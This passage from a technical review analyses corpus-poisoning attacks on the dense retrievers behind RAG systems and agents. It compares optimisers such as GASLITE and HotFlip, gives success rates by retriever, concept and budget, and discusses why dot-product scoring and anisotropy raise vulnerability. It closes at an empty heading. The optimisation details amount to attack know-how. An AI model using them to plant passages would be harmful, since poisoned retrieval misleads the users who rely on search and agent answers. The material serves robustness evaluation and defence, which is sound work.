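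Averaged over nine retrievers and eight concepts, one planted passage reached the top ten for about 42% of held-out queries. At least one of ten planted passages, which make up about 0.0001% of the collection, did so for about 64%. With ten passages, six of the nine retrievers returned a planted passage for more than half of the queries, and all nine had one in the top 100 for almost every query.

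Copying queries into the passage works very well when the attacker knows their exact wording, but it rarely works here. With ten passages, it succeeded on about 1% of queries on average, and it had a real effect only on Contriever. One likely reason is that a 100-token trigger has room for perhaps a dozen queries, and a passage that mixes a dozen different questions may not be very similar to any of them.

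Relevant text doesn't do much better, because it has to compete with the other relevant text in the corpus. In a test on E5, Ben-Tov and Sharif gave the attacker the top search result for every query in the sample and had a language model summarise those results into the planted passages. Their usual attacker gets less help, since it doesn't see the corpus. The summaries reached the top ten for 18% of held-out Potter queries and 2% of mortgage queries, compared with 81% and 72% for optimised passages.

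Results vary a great deal between concepts. Ben-Tov and Sharif publish figures for each concept on three newer retrievers, again with ten passages.

| Concept | Stella | Qwen3-Embedding | GTE-ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potter | 35 | 74 | 71 |
| Boston | 31 | 64 | 68 |
| Sandwich | 26 | 29 | 48 |
| Golf | 18 | 35 | 66 |
| Flower | 14 | 37 | 52 |
| iPhone | 13 | 26 | 33 |
| Vaccine | 13 | 40 | 36 |
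| Mortgage | 11 | 38 | 53 |
| **Average** | **20** | **43** | **53** |

Potter and Boston are the two easiest concepts to attack on all three retrievers, while iPhone is the hardest on two of them. All three concepts are names, so being a name doesn't explain the difference. The number of queries in the attacker's sample doesn't explain it either, because sandwich has the fewest and usually ranks in the middle or below. A test on one concept can therefore give a very different result from a test on eight.

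A follow-up experiment in *TROPT* uses only the Potter queries. Ten passages reached the top ten for 72% to 76% of the held-out queries on two retrievers, E5 and a commercial embedding model from OpenAI. The attacker had no access to the OpenAI model's weights and could only send it texts and read their vectors, so the result shows that a concept attack can work on a closed commercial model. But since Potter was the easiest concept on the three retrievers above, the average over several concepts may well be lower. With only 62 held-out queries, sampling error alone is about 11 percentage points either way.

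### How new the held-out queries are

Splitting the queries at random leaves some near-duplicates on both sides of the split, especially among popular queries such as questions about the price of an iPhone. If the attack succeeded only on those, it would amount to a single-query attack repeated many times.

Ben-Tov and Sharif checked this by using a separate embedding model to find, for each held-out query, the most similar query in the attacker's half. These pairs were slightly closer than random pairs from MS MARCO's training and test queries, but few were as close as paraphrases. When they scored the attack on only the 30% of held-out queries least similar to any in the attacker's half, the success rate fell from 64% to 57% for iPhone and from 72% to 59% for mortgage.

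The 64% and 72% include the distant queries, so they understate the gap between closer and distant ones. For iPhone, the attack succeeds on about 67% of the closer queries and 57% of the distant ones. For mortgage, the rates are about 78% and 59%, but there are only about 53 distant queries, so the 59% could be off by 13 points in either direction. Similarity to the attacker's sample clearly helps, but the attack still succeeds on most of the distant queries.

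An attacker may have no sample of real queries. To test this case, Ben-Tov and Sharif asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for about 250 varied queries on each concept and built the passages from those. The attack sometimes did as well as it did with real queries, but its success depended heavily on the quality of the generated set. The prompt included three example queries, so the attacker still needed some idea of what real queries look like. Three examples are much easier to get than a log of user searches, though, and anyone who has used a search engine could probably write them.

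The reported rates are for queries that name the concept. Ben-Tov and Sharif selected each concept's queries by a shared noun, and their prompt for generated queries also required the concept's name. Someone who asks what an Apple phone costs, or who played Hermione, is asking about one of these concepts without naming it. The experiment doesn't show how often such a person would see the planted passage. The attack may carry over, because an embedding retriever is supposed to place these queries near the ones that name the concept.

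### The same retrievers under three threat models

Ben-Tov and Sharif also ran indiscriminate attacks on the nine retrievers, using the 25,000 training queries and 7,000 test queries described earlier. The table compares the results with those for single queries and for concepts, giving the percentage of queries for which GASLITE got a planted passage into the top ten.

| Retriever | Single known query, 1 passage | Concept, 1 passage | Concept, 10 passages | Queries of every kind, 100 passages |
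|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 100 | 99.9 | 100 | 93.6 |
| Contriever-MS | 100 | 99.2 | 99.9 | 53.9 |
| Arctic | 100 | 51.4 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| E5 | 100 | 42.6 | 70.4 | 9.5 |
| ANCE | 100 | 29.2 | 61.0 | 12.9 |
| MPNet (dot product) | 100 | 24.7 | 55.6 | 5.7 |
| GTR-T5 | 100 | 17.0 | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| MiniLM | 100 | 12.4 | 37.9 | 0.9 |
| MPNet (cosine) | 100 | 5.0 | 26.5 | 0.5 |

The last two columns aren't a controlled comparison with the first because the budgets differ. The attacker gets more passages as the queries become less certain, yet success still falls, so the differences would be larger with equal budgets. The cleanest comparison is between the two columns with one passage each. On the cosine version of MPNet, a single passage always succeeds when the attacker knows the query's wording, but succeeds on one query in twenty when the attacker knows only the concept.

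Unlike the single-query test, the concept test with ten passages separates the retrievers, with scores from 26.5% to 100%. The indiscriminate test also separates them, in almost the same order, with only E5 and ANCE changing places. This agreement makes it more plausible that the differences come from the retrievers and not from the choice of eight concepts. Most of the indiscriminate scores are low, however, and taken alone they understate the risk of corpus poisoning for retrievers other than the two Contriever models. MiniLM scores only 0.9% on the indiscriminate test, but an attacker who targets one concept with a tenth of the budget reaches 37.9% of the relevant queries.

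On Contriever, there is little difference between targeting queries about one concept and targeting all queries, probably because its dot-product scoring gives long vectors higher scores whatever the query is about.

The success rate also depends on the cut-off. On E5, indiscriminate passages reached the top ten for 9.5% of queries and the top 100 for 56%. The top-100 rate would matter in any system that fetches a long list of candidates before choosing among them.

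The success of an indiscriminate attack can depend as much on the collection and its queries as on the retriever. On Natural Questions, a set of Google queries with a collection of about 2.7 million passages, 100 planted passages reached the top ten for 45% of queries on E5 and 41% on ANCE. That is four to five times the MS MARCO figure for E5 and about three times the figure for ANCE. Ben-Tov and Sharif attribute the difference to MS MARCO's more challenging queries. A smaller collection also has fewer passages competing for the top ten, which lowers the similarity needed to enter it, and their experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. With 500 planted passages, Zhong and colleagues reached at least half of the Natural Questions test queries on every single-vector retriever they tried, though they count the top 20 and allow passages without a message. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based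 Dense Retrievers* also scores white-box attacks on held-out queries, and finds that success varies substantially with the retriever, the dataset and the budget.

Indiscriminate passages can succeed more often in other collections than in the one they were built for. Ben-Tov and Sharif planted passages built from MS MARCO or Natural Questions queries in other collections. Success was notably higher in collections devoted to one subject, such as the scientific claims of SciFact and the financial questions of FiQA. They suggest that passages built from a varied set of queries also work well on a narrower one. Zhong and colleagues had seen similar transfer on Contriever, where 50 passages built from Natural Questions reached the top 20 for 94% of FiQA's queries. The rate was lower, at 70%, for ArguAna, a collection of only 8,600 argumentative texts, so a small collection isn't always an easy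 target. Even so, a low indiscriminate success rate on general web queries doesn't show that a specialised search tool is safe.

### Trigger words, opinions and altered queries

Several other attacks on RAG systems and agents also target a group of queries, but they define the group differently from concept attacks, and each definition requires something different from the attacker. *Phantom* and *BadRAG* (2024) use trigger words, which here are ordinary words in the user's query. *Topic-FlipRAG* (2025) is about opinions on a topic. *AgentPoison*, by Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), attacks agents, which are systems where a language model looks things up and takes actions.

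| Attack | Queries it targets | What the attacker must know | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept attack | queries about a subject | the subject and some plausible queries | passages in the collection |
| Trigger word (*Phantom*, *BadRAG*) | queries that contain a chosen word | a word that users will type | passages in the collection |
| Topic opinion (*Topic-FlipRAG*) | queries about a topic | the topic and the opinion to promote | text in the collection |
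| *AgentPoison* | queries that contain the attacker's own phrase | nothing about the user's wording | passages in the collection and part of the query |

For a trigger-word attack, a tester can decide which queries belong in the score by checking whether each one contains the word. Deciding which queries belong to a concept takes judgement. A concept attack is harder in principle, since it should also reach people who use other words. But the two attacks are more similar in practice than their definitions suggest, because the concept queries in MS MARCO all contain a common noun.

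Sung and colleagues test an attacker who knows a few words of one query, which is different from knowing a word that appears in many queries. The rarest words in a query are usually the most useful, but the attacker needs statistics about the collection to identify them. Sung and colleagues therefore treat an attacker who has the rarest words as unusually well informed, and compare this case with randomly chosen words, which require no such statistics.

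An attack that aims to change the opinion in a system's answer can get its passage retrieved and still fail if the answer leans the other way. The other retrieved passages may well argue against it. The attacker therefore has to know which side of the question a text takes, and the tester has to judge the answer as well as the ranking.

*AgentPoison* differs most from the concept attack, because the attacker's phrase must be in the user's query as well as in the planted passage. As Ben-Tov and Sharif describe it, the optimiser looks for a phrase that moves both into an empty region of the embedding space. A planted passage normally has to outscore the genuine passages near the query. Moving the query away from genuine passages lowers the threshold in the derivation above, the $k$-th best score, so the planted passage is easier to retrieve. This is realistic for an attacker who supplies the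 template for an agent's queries, or who can persuade users to paste in a piece of text. For an attacker who can only post on a public website, a success rate obtained this way is too high, because other people's queries won't contain the phrase.

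## How the search method changes the result

An attacker can average a set of query vectors in seconds, but finding a text whose vector is close to that average takes much longer. How close the text gets depends on the search program, so the choice of program can determine whether a retriever looks safe. With the same queries, retrievers and number of passages, passages from one program reached the top ten for 16% of concept queries, while those from another did so for 61%.

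### Why text is hard to search

Images are easier to attack than text because a program can change every pixel slightly. It computes the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the input raise the score fastest, takes a small step that way, and repeats. A text retriever starts by looking up a vector for each token, the token embedding, and a program can compute a gradient for that vector too. But a small step along the gradient ends at a point that isn't the embedding of any token, so the attacker can only replace one token with another.

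Testing every possible token swap is impractical. BERT, the language model behind most of the retrievers in these experiments, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, so a 100-token trigger allows about three million single-token swaps. Scoring each one exactly requires running the retriever on the changed passage. Building a good trigger also takes many swaps in a row, and a swap that helps now can block a better one later.

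### HotFlip: estimate, shortlist, check

The standard shortcut comes from *HotFlip* (2017), which used it to fool a classifier that reads text character by character. It estimates the effect of every swap from one gradient. Write $t$ for the current text, $e_{t_i}$ for the embedding of the token in position $i$, and $s(c,t)$ for the similarity between the text and the target vector $c$. If token $v$ replaces the one in position $i$, the new similarity is roughly

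$$s(c,t_{i\to v}) \approx s(c,t) + (e_v - e_{t_i})\cdot \nabla_{e_{t_i}} s(c,t),$$

where the last factor is the gradient for position $i$. Running the model once forwards and once backwards gives the gradients for all positions, and the rest is multiplication. Without the estimate, as *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out, the program would have to run the model once for every possible swap.

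The estimate assumes that the similarity keeps changing at the same rate all the way to the new token, which may be far away. For example, the similarity might start at 0.50 and at first rise by 0.2 per unit of distance, but then level off and fall.

| Candidate token | Distance from current token | Estimated similarity | True similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
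| C | 2.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

A program that relied on the estimates alone would choose C and gain nothing. Attacks on retrievers therefore use the estimates only to make a shortlist, then run the retriever on each shortlisted version and keep the best one, which here is B.

Zhong and colleagues start from a random passage in the corpus and pick one position at random at each step. In Li and colleagues' description of the procedure, the program shortlists 100 replacement tokens for that position and makes a swap only if it raises the total similarity. Over the usual 5,000 steps, it scores up to half a million candidates to write a 50-token passage.

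*White-to-Black* (2019) notes that the amount of computation such an attack needs depends heavily on the search procedure built around the estimates. The original HotFlip follows several promising sequences of swaps at once, while Zhong and colleagues follow only one. Knowing that a paper used HotFlip therefore tells the reader how the attack estimates the effect of swaps, but not how thoroughly it searches.

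### Running the same attack again

Li and colleagues reran Zhong and colleagues' published code and found that generating one passage took about four hours on a modern GPU, with most of that time spent computing gradients for each pair of query and passage. They then wrote a version that averages the query vectors first and optimizes the passage toward their average, which cut the time to 15 minutes. The table shows the percentage success at 20 on Natural Questions with ten passages.

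| Retriever | Zhong and colleagues, as published | Same code, run again | Faster version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 98.1 | 97.2 | 96.9 |
| Contriever-MS | 52.5 | 84.0 | 82.5 |
| ANCE | 14.7 | 14.3 | 22.2 |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 10.6 | 7.0 | 11.3 |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 3.8 | 1.3 | 2.9 |

The speed-up lowers the attack's success rate little, if at all. The new runs also reproduce most of the published results, but not those for Contriever-MS. With a single passage, the published success rate is 0.5% and the new one is 48.4%. With 50 passages on MS MARCO, the published rate is 34.9% and the new one is 95.3%. Li and colleagues suspect a typing error and had no reply when they asked. A single typing error can't be the whole explanation, though, because all six published figures for Contriever-MS, across two datasets and three budgets, are well below the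 new ones. The published figures make this retriever look much safer than it is.

When the budget is small, the result also depends on the random start. Over five random starts with one passage on Contriever, the faster version averaged 73.1% with a standard deviation of about 20 points, compared with under 3 points for the original code. Li and colleagues attribute the wider spread to using one gradient instead of a sum over many queries. That explanation is hard to accept, because for the same batch of queries the gradient of the average similarity is the average of the gradients. Some other difference between the two programs seems more likely. Whatever the cause, a single run of this attack with a single passage is weak evidence about the retriever.

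Li and colleagues also varied the number of steps on Contriever-MS from 1,000 to 20,000. Attacks generally succeeded more often with more steps, especially when they used one passage. The usual 5,000 steps is a compromise between attack success and computing time, so a tester who stops there may be measuring an attack that is still improving.

### What GASLITE changes

GASLITE, Ben-Tov and Sharif's optimiser, keeps HotFlip's estimate, shortlist and exact check. It starts from ordinary text written by a small language model and runs for 100 rounds.

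To get better estimates at the start of each round, the program makes 50 copies of the current trigger, changes one random token in each, and averages their gradients. A single gradient describes only the area right around the point where it was computed, and swapping a token moves well outside that area. Averaging over nearby texts gives a rougher estimate of a wider area, which helps get the right tokens onto the shortlist. ARCA, an earlier attack on language models, used the same averaging for one position at a time.

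The program then picks 20 positions at random and works through them in order. At each position, it scores the 128 most promising tokens exactly, keeps the best (which may be the token already there), and moves on with the updated trigger. HotFlip computes a new gradient for every swap, whereas GASLITE averages 50 gradients and uses the result for all 20 positions. GASLITE therefore computes more gradients per position (2.5), but averaging them makes the result more accurate.

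Before scoring a candidate, GASLITE converts the tokens to text, tokenizes the text again and discards the candidate if the tokens have changed. With BERT's tokenizer, for example, the fragments "se", "rc" and "itia" in the middle of a word come back as "ser", "cit" and "ia". A program that skips this check can optimize a token sequence that no text produces.

### Sixty-one per cent against sixteen

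Ben-Tov and Sharif gave each method up to 4,000 seconds on one GPU to write each passage. With ten passages per concept, GASLITE reached the top ten for 61% of held-out queries on average, Zhong and colleagues' method for 16%, and query stuffing for 1%. (Their figures for the individual retrievers average 64% for GASLITE, and they don't explain the difference.) GASLITE used about 80% of the allowed time, Zhong and colleagues' method used all of it, and stuffing used almost none. Ten GASLITE passages therefore take about nine hours on one GPU, which may be why testers settle for weaker attacks.

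The older method was at a disadvantage in this comparison because Ben-Tov and Sharif ran its slow original code. At the speed Li and colleagues measured, 4,000 seconds covers only about 1,400 of the usual 5,000 steps, though their GPU and passage length were different. Part of the loss also came from passages whose tokens changed when written out as text. A faster version with a token check would probably do better than 16%.

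Ben-Tov and Sharif also tested ARCA and GCG, two strong optimisers first built to make chat models break their rules, and gave both the centroid as a target. With one passage, on E5 and the Potter queries, GASLITE got closer to the centroid than either, reached the top ten more often and varied least over five random starts. They report that the optimisers had generally levelled off by 4,000 seconds, so more time alone probably wouldn't have closed the gap.

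A weak optimiser can also rank retrievers' vulnerability incorrectly. With one passage per concept, Zhong and colleagues' method succeeded on 2.4% of queries on Contriever, while GASLITE succeeded on nearly all. On MiniLM, the two methods' success rates were much closer, at 8.2% and 12.4%. A tester with only the older method would conclude that Contriever is safer than MiniLM, when it's the most vulnerable of the nine retrievers tested. Across all nine, the rank correlation between the two methods' results is only 0.5.

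Conclusions about the attacker's constraints may also depend on the optimiser. Zhong and colleagues' single passage on Contriever lost most of its success when it had to carry a message. In a GASLITE test on three concepts, a trigger alone reached 58.7% and a trigger after a message reached 52.6%, a difference well within the variation between runs and concepts. The two studies used different retrievers and passage lengths, so the optimiser may not be the only reason their results differ, but a stronger search seems able to make up for most of the space a message takes.

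The effect of passage length may also depend on the search method. Zhong and colleagues found no benefit from going beyond 20 tokens; their attack succeeded 81.6% of the time with 20 tokens and 79.2% with 100. With GASLITE, the passage's similarity to its target kept rising until about 200 tokens. Perhaps Zhong and colleagues' search can't use the extra tokens because it swaps only one at a time.

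### Which change matters most

Ben-Tov and Sharif removed the parts of GASLITE in turn to find out what each contributes. They tested each version on E5 with the Potter queries and one passage, using five random starts.

| Version | Similarity to the centroid | Success at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Full GASLITE | 0.975 | 84.6% |
| One swap per round | 0.973 | 80.7% |
| No token check | 0.971 | 74.4% |
| No gradient averaging | 0.966 | 71.2% |
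| Older objective and no gradient averaging | 0.822 | 7.2% |

These figures cover only the queries the attacker already had, because the aim was to compare optimisers, not to predict success on new queries. They come from one concept on one retriever, so the sizes of the drops may differ for other concepts and retrievers.

The older objective in the last row, the sum of the similarities to each query, has the same maximum as the centroid objective. It has a lower success rate because the program must compare each candidate with every query, which is slower, so it completes less of its search. Ben-Tov and Sharif say they tuned their code for the centroid, which may exaggerate the gap. They also dropped gradient averaging from the sum version because it was too slow, so its 7.2% is more fairly compared with the centroid's 71.2% without averaging than with its 84.6% with averaging. In Li and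 colleagues' results, the two objectives had broadly similar success after the same number of steps, which fits this explanation.

In the table, removing gradient averaging lowers the passage's similarity to the centroid by only 0.009, but lowers its success rate by 13 percentage points. On E5, the genuine passages and the attacker's passage have similarity scores within a narrow range, so a small shortfall can make the attack fail on many queries. A tester who sees a similarity of 0.966 might well assume the search has finished when it could still improve.

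### Searching without swaps

The methods so far all search over tokens. Li, Eustratiadis, Lupart and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, search over vectors and convert the result back into text at the end. Their attacker has no queries and starts from an existing document, such as the top result of a search, then looks for a different text that the retriever embeds at almost the same point.

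The method needs two extra models. The first is a reconstruction model, which learns to recover a document's tokens from the vectors that the retriever computes for them. On documents from a collection it wasn't trained on, it gets about 98% to 99% of the tokens right. The second is a small network $\varphi$, trained from scratch for each target document, which shifts the document's token vectors $e_d$ so as to minimise

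$$L = \text{MSE}\big(\varphi(e_d),\, e_d\big) - \min(\text{CE},\, 5).$$

Training aims for a low mean squared error (MSE), which keeps the shifted vectors close to the original ones, and a high cross-entropy (CE), which means the reconstruction model no longer recovers the original words from them. These goals conflict, and training was unstable without the cap of 5. Every step before the last is continuous, so one gradient can adjust the whole document at once.

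Generating a document takes about two minutes, compared with seven or eight for Li and colleagues' fast version of HotFlip on the same hardware. The two minutes exclude training the reconstruction model, which an attacker has to do once for each retriever. The resulting text is nonsense, but it has much lower perplexity under a language model than HotFlip's output.

How the attack by Li, Lupart and colleagues compares with HotFlip depends on the measure, though they conclude that the two are about equally effective. The table gives their results on the SimLM retriever, with one planted document per search and at most 100 searches per dataset. They measure success at 10 and how often the planted document outranks at least one relevant document.

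| Dataset | Relevant documents per query | Top 10: HotFlip | Top 10: continuous | Outranks a relevant document: HotFlip | Outranks a relevant document: continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2019 | 95.4 | 68% | 43% | 90% | 98% |
| TREC 2020 | 66.8 | 62% | 50% | 78% | 96% |
| Touché-2020 | 19.0 | 45% | 42% | 67% | 99% |
| FiQA | 2.6 | 58% | 37% | 66% | 76% |
| Quora | 1.6 | 53% | 32% | 14% | 4% |
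| Natural Questions | 1.2 | 77% | 49% | 56% | 42% |

HotFlip reaches the top ten more often than the continuous attack on all six datasets, so it is the stronger attack here against a reader who looks only at the first page of results. The continuous attack leads on the other measure, outranking the lowest-ranked relevant document, only where queries have more relevant documents. When a query has 95 of them, the lowest may rank so far down the list that outranking it is easy.

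The continuous attack did beat HotFlip on most datasets when Li, Lupart and colleagues tested the finished documents on other retrieval models. They didn't compare it with GASLITE, which has a different aim. Their attack is meant to fill the results with useless text, and it rewrites the whole document without reserving room for a message.

### A yardstick for the search

An attack can fail because the retriever is robust or because the search didn't find effective text. Ben-Tov and Sharif partly separate these causes with the simulation described earlier, which places vectors exactly at the centroids of the query clusters instead of searching for text. This simulation, which they call the "perfect" attack, is called the reference attack here. Because it skips the slow text search, a tester can also run it with budgets of a thousand passages or more.

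In the concept setting, GASLITE achieved most of the reference attack's success on every retriever, and Ben-Tov and Sharif call its performance near-ideal. The results are very different in the indiscriminate setting. The table gives success at 10 on MS MARCO with 100 passages, in percent.

| Retriever | Zhong and colleagues' method | GASLITE | Reference attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 4.4 | 93.6 | 96.1 |
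| Arctic | 2.1 | 18.6 | 81.1 |
| Contriever-MS | 2.3 | 53.9 | 62.0 |
| E5 | 1.4 | 9.5 | 47.1 |
| ANCE | 5.1 | 12.9 | 39.0 |
| MPNet (dot product) | 1.2 | 5.7 | 18.5 |
| GTR-T5 | 0.0 | 3.4 | 11.5 |
| MiniLM | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| MPNet (cosine) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

GASLITE is the strongest attack in these experiments, but on Arctic and E5 its success rate is less than a quarter of the reference attack's. Its 9.5% success rate on E5 is therefore not good evidence that the retriever can withstand indiscriminate attacks. The 0.9% on MiniLM is more informative. Even vectors placed exactly where the method aims would succeed on only 1.3% of queries, so a better text search with the same targets would gain very little.

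The gap on Arctic and E5 could exist because the optimiser missed text that comes closer to the centroids, or because no text of that length has such a vector. The experiment does not show which explanation is correct. The reference attack assumes that every vector is available, which may not be true for real text, so in that respect it probably overstates the danger.

The reference attack can also understate the danger. Ben-Tov and Sharif label it as roughly an upper bound in one table, but say elsewhere that its vectors aren't guaranteed to be the best. Suppose three queries lie in a plane at 0, 10 and 90 degrees, with one passage to place and a threshold of 0.95 for each query.

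| Passage at | Similarity to the three queries | Average | Queries won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31° (the centroid) | 0.86, 0.94, 0.51 | 0.77 | 0 of 3 |
| 15° | 0.97, 1.00, 0.26 | 0.74 | 2 of 3 |
| 5° | 1.00, 1.00, 0.09 | 0.69 | 2 of 3 |

The query at 90 degrees pulls the centroid away from the other two, and a passage at the centroid wins none of the three. A passage at 5 degrees loses the distant query but wins the other two. If an optimiser aiming for the centroid got stuck at 15 degrees, its passage would also win two queries, so an incomplete search can beat a perfect one. Ben-Tov and Sharif acknowledge that GASLITE may find a better solution than the reference attack in this way.

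On dot-product retrievers, a real attack can also beat the reference attack by using longer vectors, which score higher. The reference attack gives its vectors a fixed length, greater than that of 99% of genuine passages. On Contriever-MS, GASLITE exceeded that length in the concept setting and beat the reference attack.

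## Why some retrievers are easier to attack than others

The two Contriever models are much more vulnerable than the rest, partly because they use the dot product, which tends to give longer vectors higher scores. Retrievers that share a similarity measure also differ widely in vulnerability, for reasons that are less certain.

### What length adds

Take three queries of length 1 at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, and a planted passage at 60 degrees.

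| Query at | Dot product, passage of length 1 | Dot product, passage of length 3 | Cosine similarity, either length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 60° | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 120° | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

An exact copy of any of these queries would have a dot product of 1 with that query, so the long passage outranks even an exact copy for all three. The extra length doesn't raise cosine similarity, and under that measure the passage exceeds the 0.85 threshold from the earlier example only for the middle query.

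A passage vector's length multiplies its cosine similarity to the query, so a longer vector raises the score only for queries less than 90 degrees away. For a query at 180 degrees, the long passage would score −1.5 instead of −0.5. This limit may hardly matter in practice. On Contriever, even the insults that Ben-Tov and Sharif chose without regard to the query had an average dot product of 0.46 with it, so a longer vector in an ordinary direction would still score higher on most queries.

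The vectors of real attack passages do get longer. On Contriever-MS, the scores given earlier for the cowboy query imply a length of about 1.53 for the query's vector and at least 2.8 for the GASLITE passage's vector. Even a length of 2 is among the largest for genuine passages. Across the dot-product models, GASLITE succeeded more often where its passages' vectors grew longer.

Ben-Tov and Sharif conclude that dot-product retrievers are more vulnerable than cosine retrievers. With one passage per concept, the attack reached the top ten for an average of 63% of queries on their four dot-product retrievers and 26% on their five cosine retrievers. Almost all of this gap comes from the two Contriever models, without which the dot-product average falls to 27%. The two MPNet models are easier to compare because they share a pretrained base. The dot-product version returned the planted passage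 about five times as often as the cosine version, but the two also differ in how they combine token vectors and in their later training, so the scoring may not account for the whole difference.

Ben-Tov and Sharif leave open why some dot-product models let an attacker stretch a vector and others don't. ANCE may resist stretching because its last step is a layer normalisation, which rescales every vector to a similar length. An unrelated insult scored 698 against a query on average, an insult with the query copied in scored 710, and a GASLITE passage scored 719. These scores are within 3% of each other, as expected if length hardly varies. Although ANCE is labelled a dot-product model, it probably behaves almost like a cosine retriever. The dot-product MPNet has no such normalisation step, and it is unknown why it resists stretching better than Contriever.

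### Contriever as a test model

Earlier attack papers, including *PoisonedRAG* and *Phantom*, often used Contriever, but it represents other retrievers poorly. With 100 passages aimed at queries of every kind, GASLITE succeeded on 94% of queries on Contriever, while the median for the nine retrievers was 9.5%. Testing only Contriever would therefore make almost any search system seem vulnerable to an attack that mostly fails on the other retrievers.

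The long vectors are one reason. Another is that Contriever is the only one of the nine that wasn't trained on MS MARCO, the source of the test queries. Its ordinary search results on MS MARCO are also much worse, with an nDCG@10 of about 21%, compared with 37% to 42% for the others. The lack of training seems to make it vulnerable to crude attacks as well. When the attacker filled a single passage with sample queries about a concept, Contriever returned it for 16% of the held-out queries, while the other retrievers never returned it. Contriever-MS, which was trained on MS MARCO, resisted that attack completely but still returned a single GASLITE passage for 99% of queries. Training on queries like those in the test therefore seems to prevent attacks that copy sample queries, but not attacks that exploit long vectors.

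Contriever also makes it hard to compare attackers. One optimised passage per concept already succeeds on nearly every query, so a test on Contriever can't show whether ten passages would work better or whether knowing more about the queries would help the attacker. With a weak optimiser, Contriever can even look safer than other retrievers, as it did next to MiniLM when the single-passage test used Zhong and colleagues' method.

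### When unrelated texts look alike

Many retrievers place all texts in a narrow cone of the embedding space, so even unrelated texts look similar. This property is called anisotropy. In an isotropic space, vectors point evenly in all directions, and two unrelated texts have a cosine similarity near zero, typically within about 0.04 of it for vectors of 768 numbers. E5 is clearly anisotropic, with an average similarity of 0.685 between the queries and the unrelated insults, compared with 0.016 for MiniLM.

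Anisotropy doesn't obviously help an attacker, because genuine passages get the higher scores too. The advantage appears in the centroid. For query vectors of length 1, the squared length of the centroid $c$ is the average similarity over all pairs of queries:

$$\|c\|^2 = \frac{1}{|Q|^2}\sum_{q,\,q'\in Q} Emb_R(q)\cdot Emb_R(q') \approx \rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the similarity of two typical queries in the sample. As explained earlier, the best single vector has an average similarity to the queries equal to the length of $c$, which is about $\sqrt{\rho}$. If the similarities above are typical of any two unrelated texts, a vector along the middle of E5's cone has a similarity of about 0.83 to every query, while an ordinary unrelated text has 0.69. On MiniLM, the best vector reaches only about 0.13.

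These figures need to be compared with the scores a passage has to beat. On E5, the top genuine passages for the two example queries scored between 0.85 and 0.91, so a vector in the middle of the cone falls short by less than 0.1. On MiniLM, insults with the query copied in had an average similarity of 0.62 and only a third of them reached the top ten, so a vector at 0.13 falls far short. An attacker on E5 therefore starts close to the threshold for all queries, and aiming at one subject may be enough to cross it.

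The reference attack, which places vectors at the centroids without searching for text, supports this explanation. It did far better on E5 than on MiniLM with queries from both MS MARCO and Natural Questions. On Natural Questions, 100 vectors reached 85% of queries on E5 and 5% on MiniLM. So the gap comes from where the vectors lie, and a better optimiser wouldn't close it.

Model size doesn't seem to explain the difference between MiniLM and E5, although MiniLM has 23 million parameters and E5 has 109 million. The cosine MPNet has the same number of parameters as E5, the same vector size and almost the same search quality on MS MARCO, but the reference attack did no better on it than on MiniLM. Its average similarity between unrelated texts is 0.001.

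The pattern is less consistent across more retrievers. For the eight cosine retrievers that Ben-Tov and Sharif attacked, including the three newer ones, the table lists the average similarity between a query and an unrelated insult alongside GASLITE's success with ten passages per concept.

| Retriever | Similarity of unrelated texts | Concept queries reached (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Arctic | 0.17 | 79 |
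| E5 | 0.69 | 70 |
| GTE-ModernBERT | 0.37 | 53 |
| GTR-T5 | 0.40 | 45 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.13 | 43 |
| MiniLM | 0.02 | 38 |
| MPNet (cosine) | 0.00 | 27 |
| Stella | 0.20 | 20 |

The rank correlation is about 0.5, which could easily be chance with eight retrievers. Arctic and Stella have similar values in the middle column but are at opposite ends of the last one. The measure is rough because some retrievers put an instruction in front of each query but not each passage, which may push their embeddings apart and hide how crowded the space is. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared random pairs of texts instead, found that vulnerability tends to rise with anisotropy, and left the question of cause to later work.

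*MemPoison* (2026), which studies planted entries in the long-term memory of AI agents, used a different attack and also found that more anisotropic embedding models tended to be easier to attack. It measured anisotropy on 5,000 random pairs of texts. E5 was again among the easier targets, and MiniLM and the cosine MPNet again had more evenly spread vectors. Since these are the same models, the result is stronger evidence that the pattern holds for another kind of attack than that it holds for retrievers in general.

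### Hubs

A hub is an item that appears in the top results for disproportionately many searches. Hubs also occur without an attacker. *When Global Gating Is Enough* (2026) credits Radovanović and colleagues with describing how some points in high-dimensional data are neighbours of unusually many others. Hubness describes how one vector relates to the rest. *MemPoison* links it to anisotropy, a property of the whole embedding space, by arguing that crowded spaces are more prone to hubs.

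An attacker who maximises similarity to a centroid is trying to build a hub. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) distinguishes universal hubs, which dominate the results for virtually all queries, from domain-specific hubs, which dominate the results for queries on one topic. Indiscriminate attacks aim for the first kind and concept attacks for the second.

Natural hubs are a poor guide to how strong a planted hub can be. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) compared the two kinds in searches for images and sounds. On MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, a planted hub was the top result for 21,136 queries, while the strongest natural hub was the top result for 102. The smallest gap was a factor of 1.9, on a collection of bird photographs with another model. Even this factor understates the difference, because a natural hub is a correct answer to some of the queries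 it appears for. In the bird collection, a natural hub was relevant to 28 queries on average, so one that appeared for 100 queries was a wrong answer for about 72 of them.

These attackers had an easier search than one who has to write text, because images and sounds can be changed by tiny amounts. But the results show that a retriever can look well behaved on ordinary data and still allow a much stronger hub, so counting the natural hubs in a text collection wouldn't be enough to show how vulnerable its retriever is.

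### Eight retrievers attacked with HotFlip

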